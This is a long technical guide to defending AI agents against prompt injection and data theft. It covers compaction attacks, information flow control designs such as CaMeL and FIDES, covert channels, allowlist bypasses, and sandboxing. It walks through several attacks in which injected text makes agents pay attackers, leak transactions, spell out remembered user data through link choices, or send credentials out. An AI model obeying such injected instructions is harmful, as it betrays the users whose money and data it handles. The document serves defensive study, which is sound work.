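When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues call this compaction. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. A system that derives permission from the user's latest message then treats the summary as the user's request, including anything the summary repeats from an email or document.

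In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question does not require one. When the conversation is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then uses the summary to derive a new policy, which permits a transfer to the attacker's account. In 100 test cases, the attack succeeded 31 times after compaction with Progent, and 33 times on an agent with no such protection.

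Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write a new policy for every request. By default, it writes one policy per session, which a later summary cannot affect. But the default was barely usable for longer conversations. The agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 with a new policy for each request.

A variation on the attack needs no hidden instruction. The user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which lists a different account as ordinary information. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies that one model derived from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while those derived from the user's own words never did. In 80 runs under such a policy, the agent sent the money to the attacker 33 times. The models that wrote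 the summaries usually marked injected instructions as suspicious, but rarely marked account numbers that looked like normal data.

Fei and colleagues propose giving the summary to the agent and the user's original messages to the policy writer. The software adds a code that an attacker cannot forge to each message as it arrives, and copies the messages unchanged across every compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. Missing messages matter because the user may have cancelled an earlier request in one of them. In 40 attacked conversations where the agent read the summary, no attacker's action succeeded. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks when the software presented the summary as a tool result, against 27 in the same conversations without compaction. Fei and colleagues tested the fix on replayed conversations and have not yet built it into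 a product.

### Resources the assistant acquires during a task

A policy that covers every tool at the start of a task may not cover what the assistant obtains during it. A successful call can return a new account, a password or a cloud computer, any of which gives the assistant new authority. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an assistant that may spend $20 on one computer with read-only access. The computer it buys comes with an administrator's credentials, but a check on the purchase would find nothing wrong because the price, seller and delivery are all as agreed.

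Spending limits do not solve this. An assistant could sign up for four free services under different names when the user wanted at most one, or get a refund for a service whose password still works.

Zhu and Wang's software quarantines each new resource so that the model can't use it. It then checks with the provider what the resource actually permits and compares the answer with the limits for the task. If the resource passes, the model receives a reference to it, while the software keeps the real credentials. In tests, the software accepted all 20 acceptable sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang wrote the sequences themselves, so the results show that the software follows its own rules, but not that those rules cover what happens with real providers.

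The supplier's email might direct the invoice assistant to a billing website that requires an account. If the website accepts uploads, the account becomes a new sink, even though opening it could look like part of the task. The designer can withhold any new login, key or sharing link from the model until someone has added it to the tables of sources and sinks.

### A rule for the invoice case

For the request to check the invoice against a bank statement and reply to the supplier, an operator could write these rules:

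| Proposed call | Runs only if |
|---|---|
| Search mail | The sender is the address the user picked, and the period is the last 90 days |
| Open a message | The message appeared in the results of that search |
| Read a bank statement | The statement belongs to the account the user picked and covers one of the last three months |
| Send mail | The only recipient is the address the user picked, there is no attachment, and the assistant has not yet sent a message for this request |
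| Anything else | Never |

As with the fixed sender in the search tool, the user picks the supplier's address and the bank account before the model reads any mail. The software stores both choices outside the conversation, so a later summary cannot change them.

Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to send the bank statements to an outside address, and the model proposes that message. The software refuses the call because the recipient is not the address the user picked. It also refuses a call that copies in the outside address, because the rule permits only one recipient.

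Now suppose the hidden text is a request to include the user's last ten transactions in the reply, supposedly so the supplier can reconcile its records. The model reads the statement, as the task requires, and writes the transactions into the body of the message. The recipient is correct, there is no attachment, and this is the first message, so the call runs and the transactions go to whoever controls the supplier's mailbox.

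The operator could stop this by writing the reply in advance and letting the model fill in only a date. If the date must fall within the last three months, the message can carry no more information than two digits of an account number. Hidden text could still make the assistant give the wrong date, and a prewritten reply would be useless if the user wanted the assistant to answer the supplier's questions.

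## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The last rule for the invoice assistant fixed the recipient, banned attachments and allowed one message, but the user's last ten transactions could still reach the supplier in the body of the reply. The rule checked the call's arguments but not where their text came from. Information flow control attaches labels to data, keeps them attached as the assistant copies or combines the data, and blocks any operation that would move the data somewhere its labels forbid. It can do this without recognising an attack or understanding a message.

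### Labels and how they combine

The idea comes from research on operating systems. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that access controls decide who may open a file but do not follow the information afterwards. In her model every item has a security class. A flow relation, written A → B, means that information in class A may move into class B. A combining operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several items. If a program computes a value from items a₁ to aₙ and writes it to b, the model requires that

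class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A value computed from a medical record and a financial record may go only to places cleared for both kinds.

Under a few reasonable assumptions, classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class that covers both. One assumption is that if information may move from A to B and from B to C, it may also move from A to C. Otherwise a program could make a forbidden move in two permitted steps. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is secure on its own, so software can check an assistant's calls one at a time.

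Denning's examples concern secrecy, which limits where data may go. An assistant also needs to label data by how trustworthy it is, to limit what that data may influence. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt trace trustworthiness labels to a 1977 report by K. J. Biba, in which a program that reads less trustworthy information becomes less trustworthy itself.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both labels to assistants. The secrecy label is the set of people who may read an item, and the trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". When the assistant derives z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

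readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trust(z) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, and untrusted otherwise

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The software then applies two rules when the model proposes a call:

- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences may run only if trusted data alone led to the decision to make it, and its arguments are trusted.
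- **Permitted flow.** Data d may go to a set of recipients P only if P ⊆ readers(d), meaning that every recipient may already read it.

Under the flow rule, hidden text can still inject instructions that make the assistant send a message, but the message can carry data only to people already entitled to it.

### The invoice case, line by line

The user's request is the same as before: check the invoice against the bank statement and send the supplier the payment date. Costa and colleagues treat a user's request as trusted and public by default. For email, they suggest the sender and recipients as the readers. With those choices, the labels are:

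| Item | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The request, including the address the user picked | Trusted | Anyone |
| 2. The supplier's email, with its hidden text | Untrusted | The user and the supplier |
| 3. The bank statement | Trusted | The user |
| 4. A reply that the model writes from items 1 to 3 | Untrusted | The user |

Payment references on the statement would need their own untrusted label, since other people write them. The last row follows from the combining rules. One of the three inputs is untrusted, so the reply is too. Only the user may read it, because everyone ∩ {user, supplier} ∩ {user} = {user}.

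The flow rule now gives these answers:

1. Hidden text makes the model send the statement to an outside address. The attacker is not in {user}, so the software refuses.
2. Hidden text makes the model put ten transactions in the reply to the supplier. The supplier is not in {user}, so the software refuses.
3. The model ignores the hidden text and writes a reply that contains only the payment date. The software refuses this too, because the date came from the statement.
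4. The model thanks the supplier for the invoice without ever opening the statement. That reply combines items 1 and 2 only, so the supplier may read it, and the flow rule allows it.

The second refusal stops the leak that the argument rules missed. The third blocks the task the user asked for, because the labels record that the date and the ten transactions came from the same file but not that the date is harmless. Letting the date through requires an exception.

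The trust rule is even stricter. If one model reads everything, the supplier's email has influenced every later decision, so the rule blocks even the thank-you note. Labels only become more restrictive as data combines, so after a few tool calls an assistant built this way can do little except talk to its user. The designs that follow are meant to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

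### CaMeL: a plan written before any mail arrives

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a check on CaMeL's plans before they run, describes CaMeL's three parts. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores each result as a labelled variable.

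Each label records the value's sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data rather than serving as tokens that grant access to a resource. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or refuses the call based on the labels.

For the invoice request, the program might look like this:

1. Get the latest email from the address the user picked.
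2. Ask the reading model for the amount on the invoice.
3. Find the payment of that amount on the bank statement.
4. Send the date of that payment to the address the user picked.

The hidden instruction reaches the reading model at step 2. That model can return a wrong amount, but it cannot call a tool or add a step, because the planning model never sees its output. At step 4 the interpreter finds that the date derives from the statement, and a policy that enforces the flow rule blocks it from being sent.

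Separating the models is not enough without the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with policies switched off and MiMo-v2.5 as the model, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. In two other trials, the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file said, with a branch for each tool, which let the untrusted text control the assistant again. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but with what the paper calls a "utility collapse".

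*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, measured the effect on task completion by running CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). Progent, which checks arguments against a policy without labels, completed 59 tasks and let 24 attacks through. SecureClaw's own system also completed 59 and let 4 through. Because the adapter was a competitor's, these results may understate CaMeL's performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller loss, with task completion on AgentDojo falling by up to 30% for CaMeL and similar designs.

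*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents that each have some of the tools, so data must keep its labels when one agent passes it to another.

### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the conversation

CaMeL fixes its plan before it sees any data, which rules out tasks where the next step depends on what an email says. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other data stays visible. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or ask a reading model that has no tools to process it.

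The planning model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the rules may block later tool calls. To reduce this problem, FIDES can limit the form of the reading model's answer. Suppose the user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model asks the reading model whether any email does, and accepts only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it asks for the details and passes them to the calendar tool without opening them. Untrusted text has then influenced the plan by one bit, which a policy can allow.

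Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with an undefended agent and with an ordinary agent under the same label rules but without hidden variables. The table gives the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo tasks | Undefended | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
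| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The middle column shows how spreading labels affect an ordinary agent. The travel tasks avoided the effect because the rules allow most travel tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, provided that no secret leaves. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner is the one in the middle column. FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent. Most of that gap comes from the difficulty of working with variables, since FIDES still averaged only 60.6% with its rules switched off. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

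Against the undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded, while none broke the rules of FIDES when they were on. AgentDojo scored three attacks on FIDES as successes, all in Slack tasks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting the runs by hand. The cases they discount include messages the rules allow and attacks that only change the wording of an answer. With the rules off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, about as many as a simple filter that removes unneeded tools at the start.

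The way they assigned trust labels probably helped. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. A designer has no list of attacks for a real mailbox and would have to mark more fields as untrusted, which would block more tasks. They also left out the limited answer forms described above, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results give little evidence of how well those forms work.

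### PRUDENTIA: planning to need fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, argue that earlier tests measured the drawbacks of label rules unfairly. The tests compared a defended agent that received no human help with an undefended one that acted without asking. Many real agents, such as GitHub Copilot, ask the user before any action with consequences. Labels let software prove some of those actions safe and skip the question. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals each agent needs and the share of tasks it completes without any.

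PRUDENTIA adds planning to FIDES. In FIDES, the model proposes calls without being shown the rules and gets feedback when the software refuses a call. PRUDENTIA puts the rules in the tool descriptions and gives the model the current label of its conversation. Before opening a hidden variable, the model must write down its reason and the calls it will make afterwards.

It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs that the user wants the assistant to do. If the user endorses the email before the model opens it, one approval covers all ten jobs; otherwise the user has to approve ten separate calls. When the model only needs to show text to the user, it can open the variable without asking for endorsement, since no later call depends on the label.

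With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with label rules | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

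Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with someone approving everything. On this benchmark, a strong model with good planning recovered nearly all the usefulness lost to label rules. The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approval and needed 23.8 approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3% and needed 7.8. PRUDENTIA also costs more to run, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with label rules.

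Kolluri and colleagues also ran PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the website. The users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to open untrusted text to choose its next step.

Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals without attacks and assumed that the user always says yes. If the user says yes without checking, an endorsement is riskier than a single approval because it covers everything in the item. If the email with ten jobs also contained an eleventh hidden in white text, the user would have endorsed that one too. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement question to later work. They also note that labels replace approvals only as a defence against attacks,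 since a model can misread a request even when nobody is attacking it.

### Conflux: names in place of a trust label

Conflux, by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, requires everyone who influenced an action to have permission for it. It replaces the single trust label with a set of names. Nobody has to write label policies, because the rule uses the permissions an organisation already has. But its proof covers less than the invoice case needs. It treats a message as a disclosure, which is subject to separate checks on visibility and consent, and it makes no claim about data theft. It also does not check whether the recipient or amount in a permitted action is safe.

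Its other contribution is a way of testing such rules without a language model. A benchmark like AgentDojo measures whether particular attacks succeed against particular models, so a defence can score perfectly because the agent never attempted anything dangerous. The tester, SLED, takes a formal description of a defence, including its users, permissions, documents and tools. It allows the model to propose any call the interface accepts at each step, and searches every sequence of calls up to a set length. It then reports one of four outcomes: it exhausted the possibilities without finding a violation, it found none up to the limit, it found a sequence that breaks the rule, or it could not evaluate the description.

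The number of sequences grows quickly. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt generated twelve environments with 3 to 24 users each and gave the search an hour for each at a depth of three steps. It finished three. In the largest unfinished environment, it stopped after about 259 million sequences. A companion tool, SLED-V, uses automated solvers and also weakens the defence's rules to see whether the security property then fails. If it never fails, the property holds because of how the description is written, and the result is not evidence about the defence. The model they checked most closely this way has one user and one action. Neither tool tests whether a working product matches its description.

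A separate calculation on 351 artificial cases of delegated work shows how much depends on accurate labels. Of these cases, 208 had a safe way to finish and 48 contained an attack that a careless rule would allow. Checking only the requester's permissions allowed all 208 to finish but also let all 48 attacks through. Checking everyone who might have written the data stopped the attacks but refused 35 of the 208 safe tasks, about one in six. Checking only those who had actually contributed, which requires better records, stopped every attack and refused no safe task.

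### Who sets the labels

All of these guarantees hold only if the labels are right. Mail and file services don't supply trust labels, so the designer has to wrap each tool in software that adds them. Michael and Roesner found that users of such systems can often label their own request, but not outside data or tools, and that CaMeL and FIDES fix their policies in the system's design. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao make whoever deploys AgentCap responsible for setting its labels correctly, and state that the system cannot make up for a source wrongly marked as trusted.

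Some labels are easy to derive. A mail provider can authenticate a sender's address, and the system records when a message arrived, so software can mark both as trusted and the subject and body as untrusted. Files are harder, because software that takes the label from a file's owner would trust a supplier's PDF that the user saved. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof requires that copying never drops an author from the record. Labels that list who may read the data can also be wrong. If the designer takes them from a file's sharing settings, the label on an overshared salary spreadsheet will let the assistant send it to the whole company.

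Even a complete record of who wrote each message can miss an influence on the assistant. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a relay that forwards one trusted person's message and suppresses another that contradicts it. The record shows who wrote the delivered message, but whoever controls the relay has changed what the assistant does.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

In many tasks, such as paying a bill according to a letter, the assistant cannot know its next step until it has read something an outsider wrote. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are of this kind. In the invoice case, the supplier's email might ask the user to send the reply to a new address for its accounts department. This address comes from untrusted text, so the trusted-action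 rule does not allow it as a recipient. The label is the same whether the supplier has moved its accounts department or someone has broken into its mailbox.

The designer can refuse such tasks, limit the untrusted answer to a few fixed choices, or ask the user to endorse the text. None of these options lets the software settle the question itself. The LLMbda paper compares the attacks that still succeeded against four systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, and finds that they are the same few cases. In one, the user had told the assistant to make a payment as instructed in a document that the attacker controlled. The paper presents these cases as the limit of information flow defences in general, because the user did ask the assistant to obey the document.

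### Leaks through the choice of action

Labels follow data that the assistant copies, but an attacker can also learn about the data from what the assistant does. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Her example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b is not zero beforehand, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even though the program never copied a into b.

An assistant can leak data in the same way. Suppose hidden text tells it to fetch one web page if the user's balance is below £1,000 and another if it is not. Neither address contains anything from the statement, so a check on the arguments alone finds nothing secret, but the attacker can tell from their server log whether the balance is below £1,000. Costa and colleagues say their guarantee covers only direct flows. Preventing indirect flows would in effect mean refusing every outward call after the assistant had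 read anything private.

Denning describes a stricter remedy that J. S. Fenton proposed for an abstract computer. The machine keeps a label for the current point in the program. When the program branches on a secret, that label becomes secret too, and the machine includes it in every check until the branch ends. An assistant could do the same with the label of its conversation, and would then refuse both fetches. The hidden variables in FIDES also help, because a planning model that has never seen the balance can't choose a page based on it. But FIDES's rules don't prevent the model from opening the variable, and neither approach covers what an observer learns from timing.

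### Wrong content in an allowed message

A label records where a text came from, and a correctly labelled text can still be false. Costa and colleagues point out that if the user asks for a summary of three emails, hidden text in one of them can make the reading model return an empty summary. Every check passes because the plan has not changed and no secret has left. A designer can require trusted arguments for the most serious actions, such as payments, but a summary of outside mail is necessarily untrusted. The interface could at least show the user which sender each statement came from.

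The reply to the user also needs checking. FIDES applies its rules just before tool calls and treats the final answer as harmless, though Costa and colleagues note that a designer can check it too. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in the answer. An assistant whose chat window loads images or displays links therefore has to apply the flow rule to every address in the reply, treating whoever runs the server at that address as the recipient.

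### Declassification

The invoice assistant still can't tell the supplier when the user paid, because the bank statement's label excludes the supplier. Finishing the task requires a deliberate, authorised exception for the payment date. Such an exception is called declassification. It relaxes a restriction based on secrecy, as endorsement relaxes one based on trust.

The exception must come from the user or from a rule written before the untrusted text arrived. The model that reads the supplier's email must not make it, just as it must not widen its own policy after reading untrusted text.

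Kolluri and colleagues do not let the model in PRUDENTIA request declassification of a whole item. They argue that whether private information may go out depends on the situation, so it is better to ask the user about each call. Declassifying a bank statement gives up control over every later message that draws on it, whereas endorsing an email is a judgement about text that already exists.

Their rules contain one automatic exception, known as robust declassification, which lets a tool that sends data run if either the trusted-action rule or the flow rule holds. If trusted data alone led to the decision to send, the message may carry data that the flow rule would block, on the assumption that the user intended it. In the invoice case, the user asked the assistant to write to the supplier and picked the address, so the exception would let the payment date through. It would also let through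 ten transactions if a reading model had written the reply while looking at both the email and the statement, unless the designer requires the body of the message to be trusted too.

FIDES offers a narrower exception based on the form of the data. Its labels can record whether a value is a yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text, and a policy can release the first two but not free text. This limits only what each value can reveal, so the designer also has to limit how many values are released. For example, 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal an eight-digit account number.

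For the invoice assistant, the designer could write an exception with these conditions:

1. Ordinary code, not a model, looks up the payment on the statement, using the amount that the reading model took from the invoice.
2. The payee on the statement must be the supplier the user picked.
3. Only the date of that payment loses its restriction, and only for a message to the address the user picked.
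4. The exception works once for each request.

Hidden text can still make the reading model return the wrong amount. The code would then find either nothing or the date of another payment to the same supplier, which is already in the supplier's records. If the payee's name on the statement doesn't match, as when a billing company collects the money, the exception does not apply and the assistant has to ask the user.

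## Restricting outbound connections

Labels and policies work only where software applies them, usually just before a tool call. But a browser can load an image in a reply without any tool call, and code that a model writes can open connections directly. Limits on outbound connections apply to the traffic, whichever part of the system produced it.

Outbound restrictions also apply no matter who gave the instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included ordinary setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes detected nothing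 unusual, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

The controls below run roughly from the strictest to the most permissive.

### No network

The strictest control removes every way for the assistant to contact a destination that an outsider can observe. For the invoice assistant, the designer would remove the web-fetch and send-mail tools and show replies as plain text. The assistant could still find the payment date, but it could not open the supplier's billing site or answer the supplier.

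OpenAI offers something close to this in ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presented it in February 2026 as an option for higher-risk users, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* later reported its release on all plans. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, as it stood in early December 2026, the setting limits web browsing to cached pages. Reading a cached page sends no request to the site, so the site's owner cannot collect data from its logs. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary replies. It cannot download files for analysis, and the user cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. Deep research and agent mode are disabled.

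On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks both live access to outside services and app actions that make changes, when these conflict with its protections. An invoice assistant built on ChatGPT could therefore lose its tool for sending mail and perhaps its access to the latest mail.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators decide which apps stay on under the setting. OpenAI advises them not to enable actions that write data unless they can confirm that a malicious actor could not see the result. This is a better test than whether an app looks internal, since SearchLeak and ReLeak both sent data out through Microsoft's own services.

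Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user can also turn it off for a single chat. Hidden text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI does not guarantee that no data will leave. It names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. It also lists "protections against URL-based data exfiltration" among ChatGPT's other defences, but the page does not explain which links these block or how.

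### A list of permitted destinations

An allowlist lets the assistant contact only named destinations. Users keep access to the sites they need most but lose every site that nobody thought to list. A product can ask the user to approve an unlisted destination, but the user may not know who runs it. The more serious weakness is what the listed sites can do.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). By default the code can contact only listed domains, including that of Anthropic's programming interface (API), which the product needs to work. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. It showed that hidden text in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to the API under the attacker's account. The network control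 allowed the upload because the domain was on the list, and no step required the user's approval.

PromptArmor credits the researcher Johann Rehberger with finding the flaw earlier, in Claude's chat product, and writes that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but the larger Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records in a separate test.

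Anthropic writes that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but that "a capability grant" may be a better description. Listing a domain makes every function it offers available to whoever controls the assistant. For example, permission to contact Anthropic's API included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account.

A domain identifies who runs a server, while a recipient is the person or account that can read the data after it arrives. One domain may serve millions of accounts, some of them the attacker's. In the invoice case, permission to contact the mail provider would let the assistant write to anyone with an email address, whereas permission to write to the supplier's address would limit it to one mailbox.

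Anthropic's fix narrows the permission from a domain to a recipient. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, runs inside the virtual machine and intercepts requests to the API. It passes only those carrying the token that Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

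Other products have had the same kind of failure. Willison has collected reports of several in which the data left through a domain on the product's own list:

| Product | Permitted domain | How an outsider got the data | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman's email assistant | Google's domain for documents and forms, as a source of images | A Google Form stored the data in the image address | Issued a fix |
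| Salesforce's Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it and read their server's log | Corrected the list and stopped the agent from linking to untrusted domains |
| Google's Antigravity coding tool | A public service that logs web requests | Anyone can open a log there and read it | Listed such leaks as known issues it was working on |

For each entry, a designer therefore needs to check whether an outsider can create an account, a form or a log on that domain, and whether the organisation that was originally trusted still owns it. The answers can change after someone has approved the list.

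A list of forbidden sites is weaker still, because the assistant can still reach any sensitive site missing from it. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Cowork browses with the user's Chrome, signed in to the user's accounts. Anthropic's default list covers banks and adult material. An organisation that also wants to keep Claude out of its password manager, cloud console or a healthcare portal has to add each one.

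### Fetching only addresses the model did not write

Many attacks tell the model to put private data into a web address and then visit it, as in the Notion demonstration. Software can prevent this by fetching an address only if the user typed it or a search returned it. It then refuses any address the model composed, without having to judge the address's content.

Anthropic introduced a rule of this kind for developers in September 2025. Its web-fetch tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in the user's messages, in results from the developer's own tools, or in earlier searches and fetches. Willison points out that "the user's messages" is a loose category, because developers often paste untrusted text into them. If the invoice assistant received the supplier's email that way, the tool could open any address in the email. Anthropic recommended the tool only for trusted environments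 or non-sensitive data, and it lets developers restrict the tool to a list of domains.

The rule also allowed Claude to open links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) reports how Ayush Paul used this to extract facts that Claude's chat product remembered about its user. Paul set up a site that claimed to need the user's name before letting an AI assistant in. The site offered a link for each letter, then further links, and Claude spelled out the answer by following them. Its choice of links carried the information, although it had written none of the addresses. Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer this way.

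Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally, and paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account and adds that the change prevents the attack "for now". As a result, users who ask Claude to read a page and check a report it links to may have to paste in the report's address or rely on a search to return it.

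### How much a choice of page can carry

Computer scientists have studied leaks like the one in Paul's attack since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives a program private data to work on and wants to be sure that the program passes it to nobody else. The program could write the data to a file or send it in a message, and an operating system can block both. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it used the machine so that another program could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information at all.

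An assistant's choice of web page can work in the same way. Suppose that it may fetch any of 1,000 pages, and that an attacker can see which one it fetched. One fetch picks out one possibility in 1,000, so it carries

log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 bits

which is the same as three decimal digits. Two fetches reveal a six-digit login code, and three reveal an eight-digit account number with a digit to spare. With N permitted pages, the number of fetches needed for an account number is log₂(10⁸) ÷ log₂(N), rounded up:

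| Permitted pages | Bits per fetch | Fetches to reveal an eight-digit account number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 27 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 2 |

The row with 26 pages corresponds to a site with one link for each letter. The attacker does not need to own the pages if they publicly display their visit counts. Timing can also carry information. If an observer can tell whether a fetch came in an odd or even second, the assistant has 2,000 distinguishable choices instead of 1,000, which adds one bit.

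Shortening the list of pages reduces the possible leak only slowly, because the number of bits each fetch can carry grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Cutting the list from 1,000 pages to 32 only halves that number. Capping the number of fetches reduces the total in direct proportion. The Claude API has such a cap, and the example that Willison quotes sets it at five. With 1,000 pages, five fetches can carry 15 digits, enough for a British account number and the six-digit code that identifies the branch. Stealing ten 40-character transactions, at about five bits a character, would take roughly 200 fetches, so the cap would prevent it.

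A designer can also have the invoice assistant fetch every page it needs before it opens the bank statement, so that the statement's contents cannot affect which pages it fetches. This order does not work for tasks in which the statement determines what to look up.

### Images and links

Restricting the fetch tool does not stop the user's browser from loading a picture in the reply. The chat window can block outside images, or load them only from permitted servers, and it can show links as plain text. This would have stopped EchoLeak. Users lose web pictures and clickable links to sources, but uploaded and generated images can remain, as they do in Lockdown Mode.

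The rule has to cover every place where the assistant's output appears. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain external images, so data left when the user opened a message. OneDrive can also create download links that need no sign-in, so an attacker who obtained one could download the file.

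The length of a leaked text is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since anyone who has a link that opens a file without a password can read the whole document. Before relying on limits like those in the previous calculation, a designer needs to keep such links and all access keys out of the model's input.

Even when links appear as plain text, a user who copies a long address from the reply into a browser sends whatever it contains, much as if they had clicked a link.

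### Isolating code

A model that can run code needs no fetch tool, because the code can contact any server that the machine can reach. Anthropic puts a different boundary around the code in each of three products:

| Product | Where the code runs | What it can reach | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat product | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer | A lasting workspace and direct access to local files |
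| Claude Code | The user's computer, inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces | Files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | Some convenience, since network access needs an exception |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selected and the listed domains | Live monitoring by an employer's security software, which cannot see inside |

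The sandbox in Claude Code leaves files readable, so Claude could still read the credentials when given the phishing prompt, but it would have no network connection to send them out. Anthropic also reports that adding the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because code can run freely inside it.

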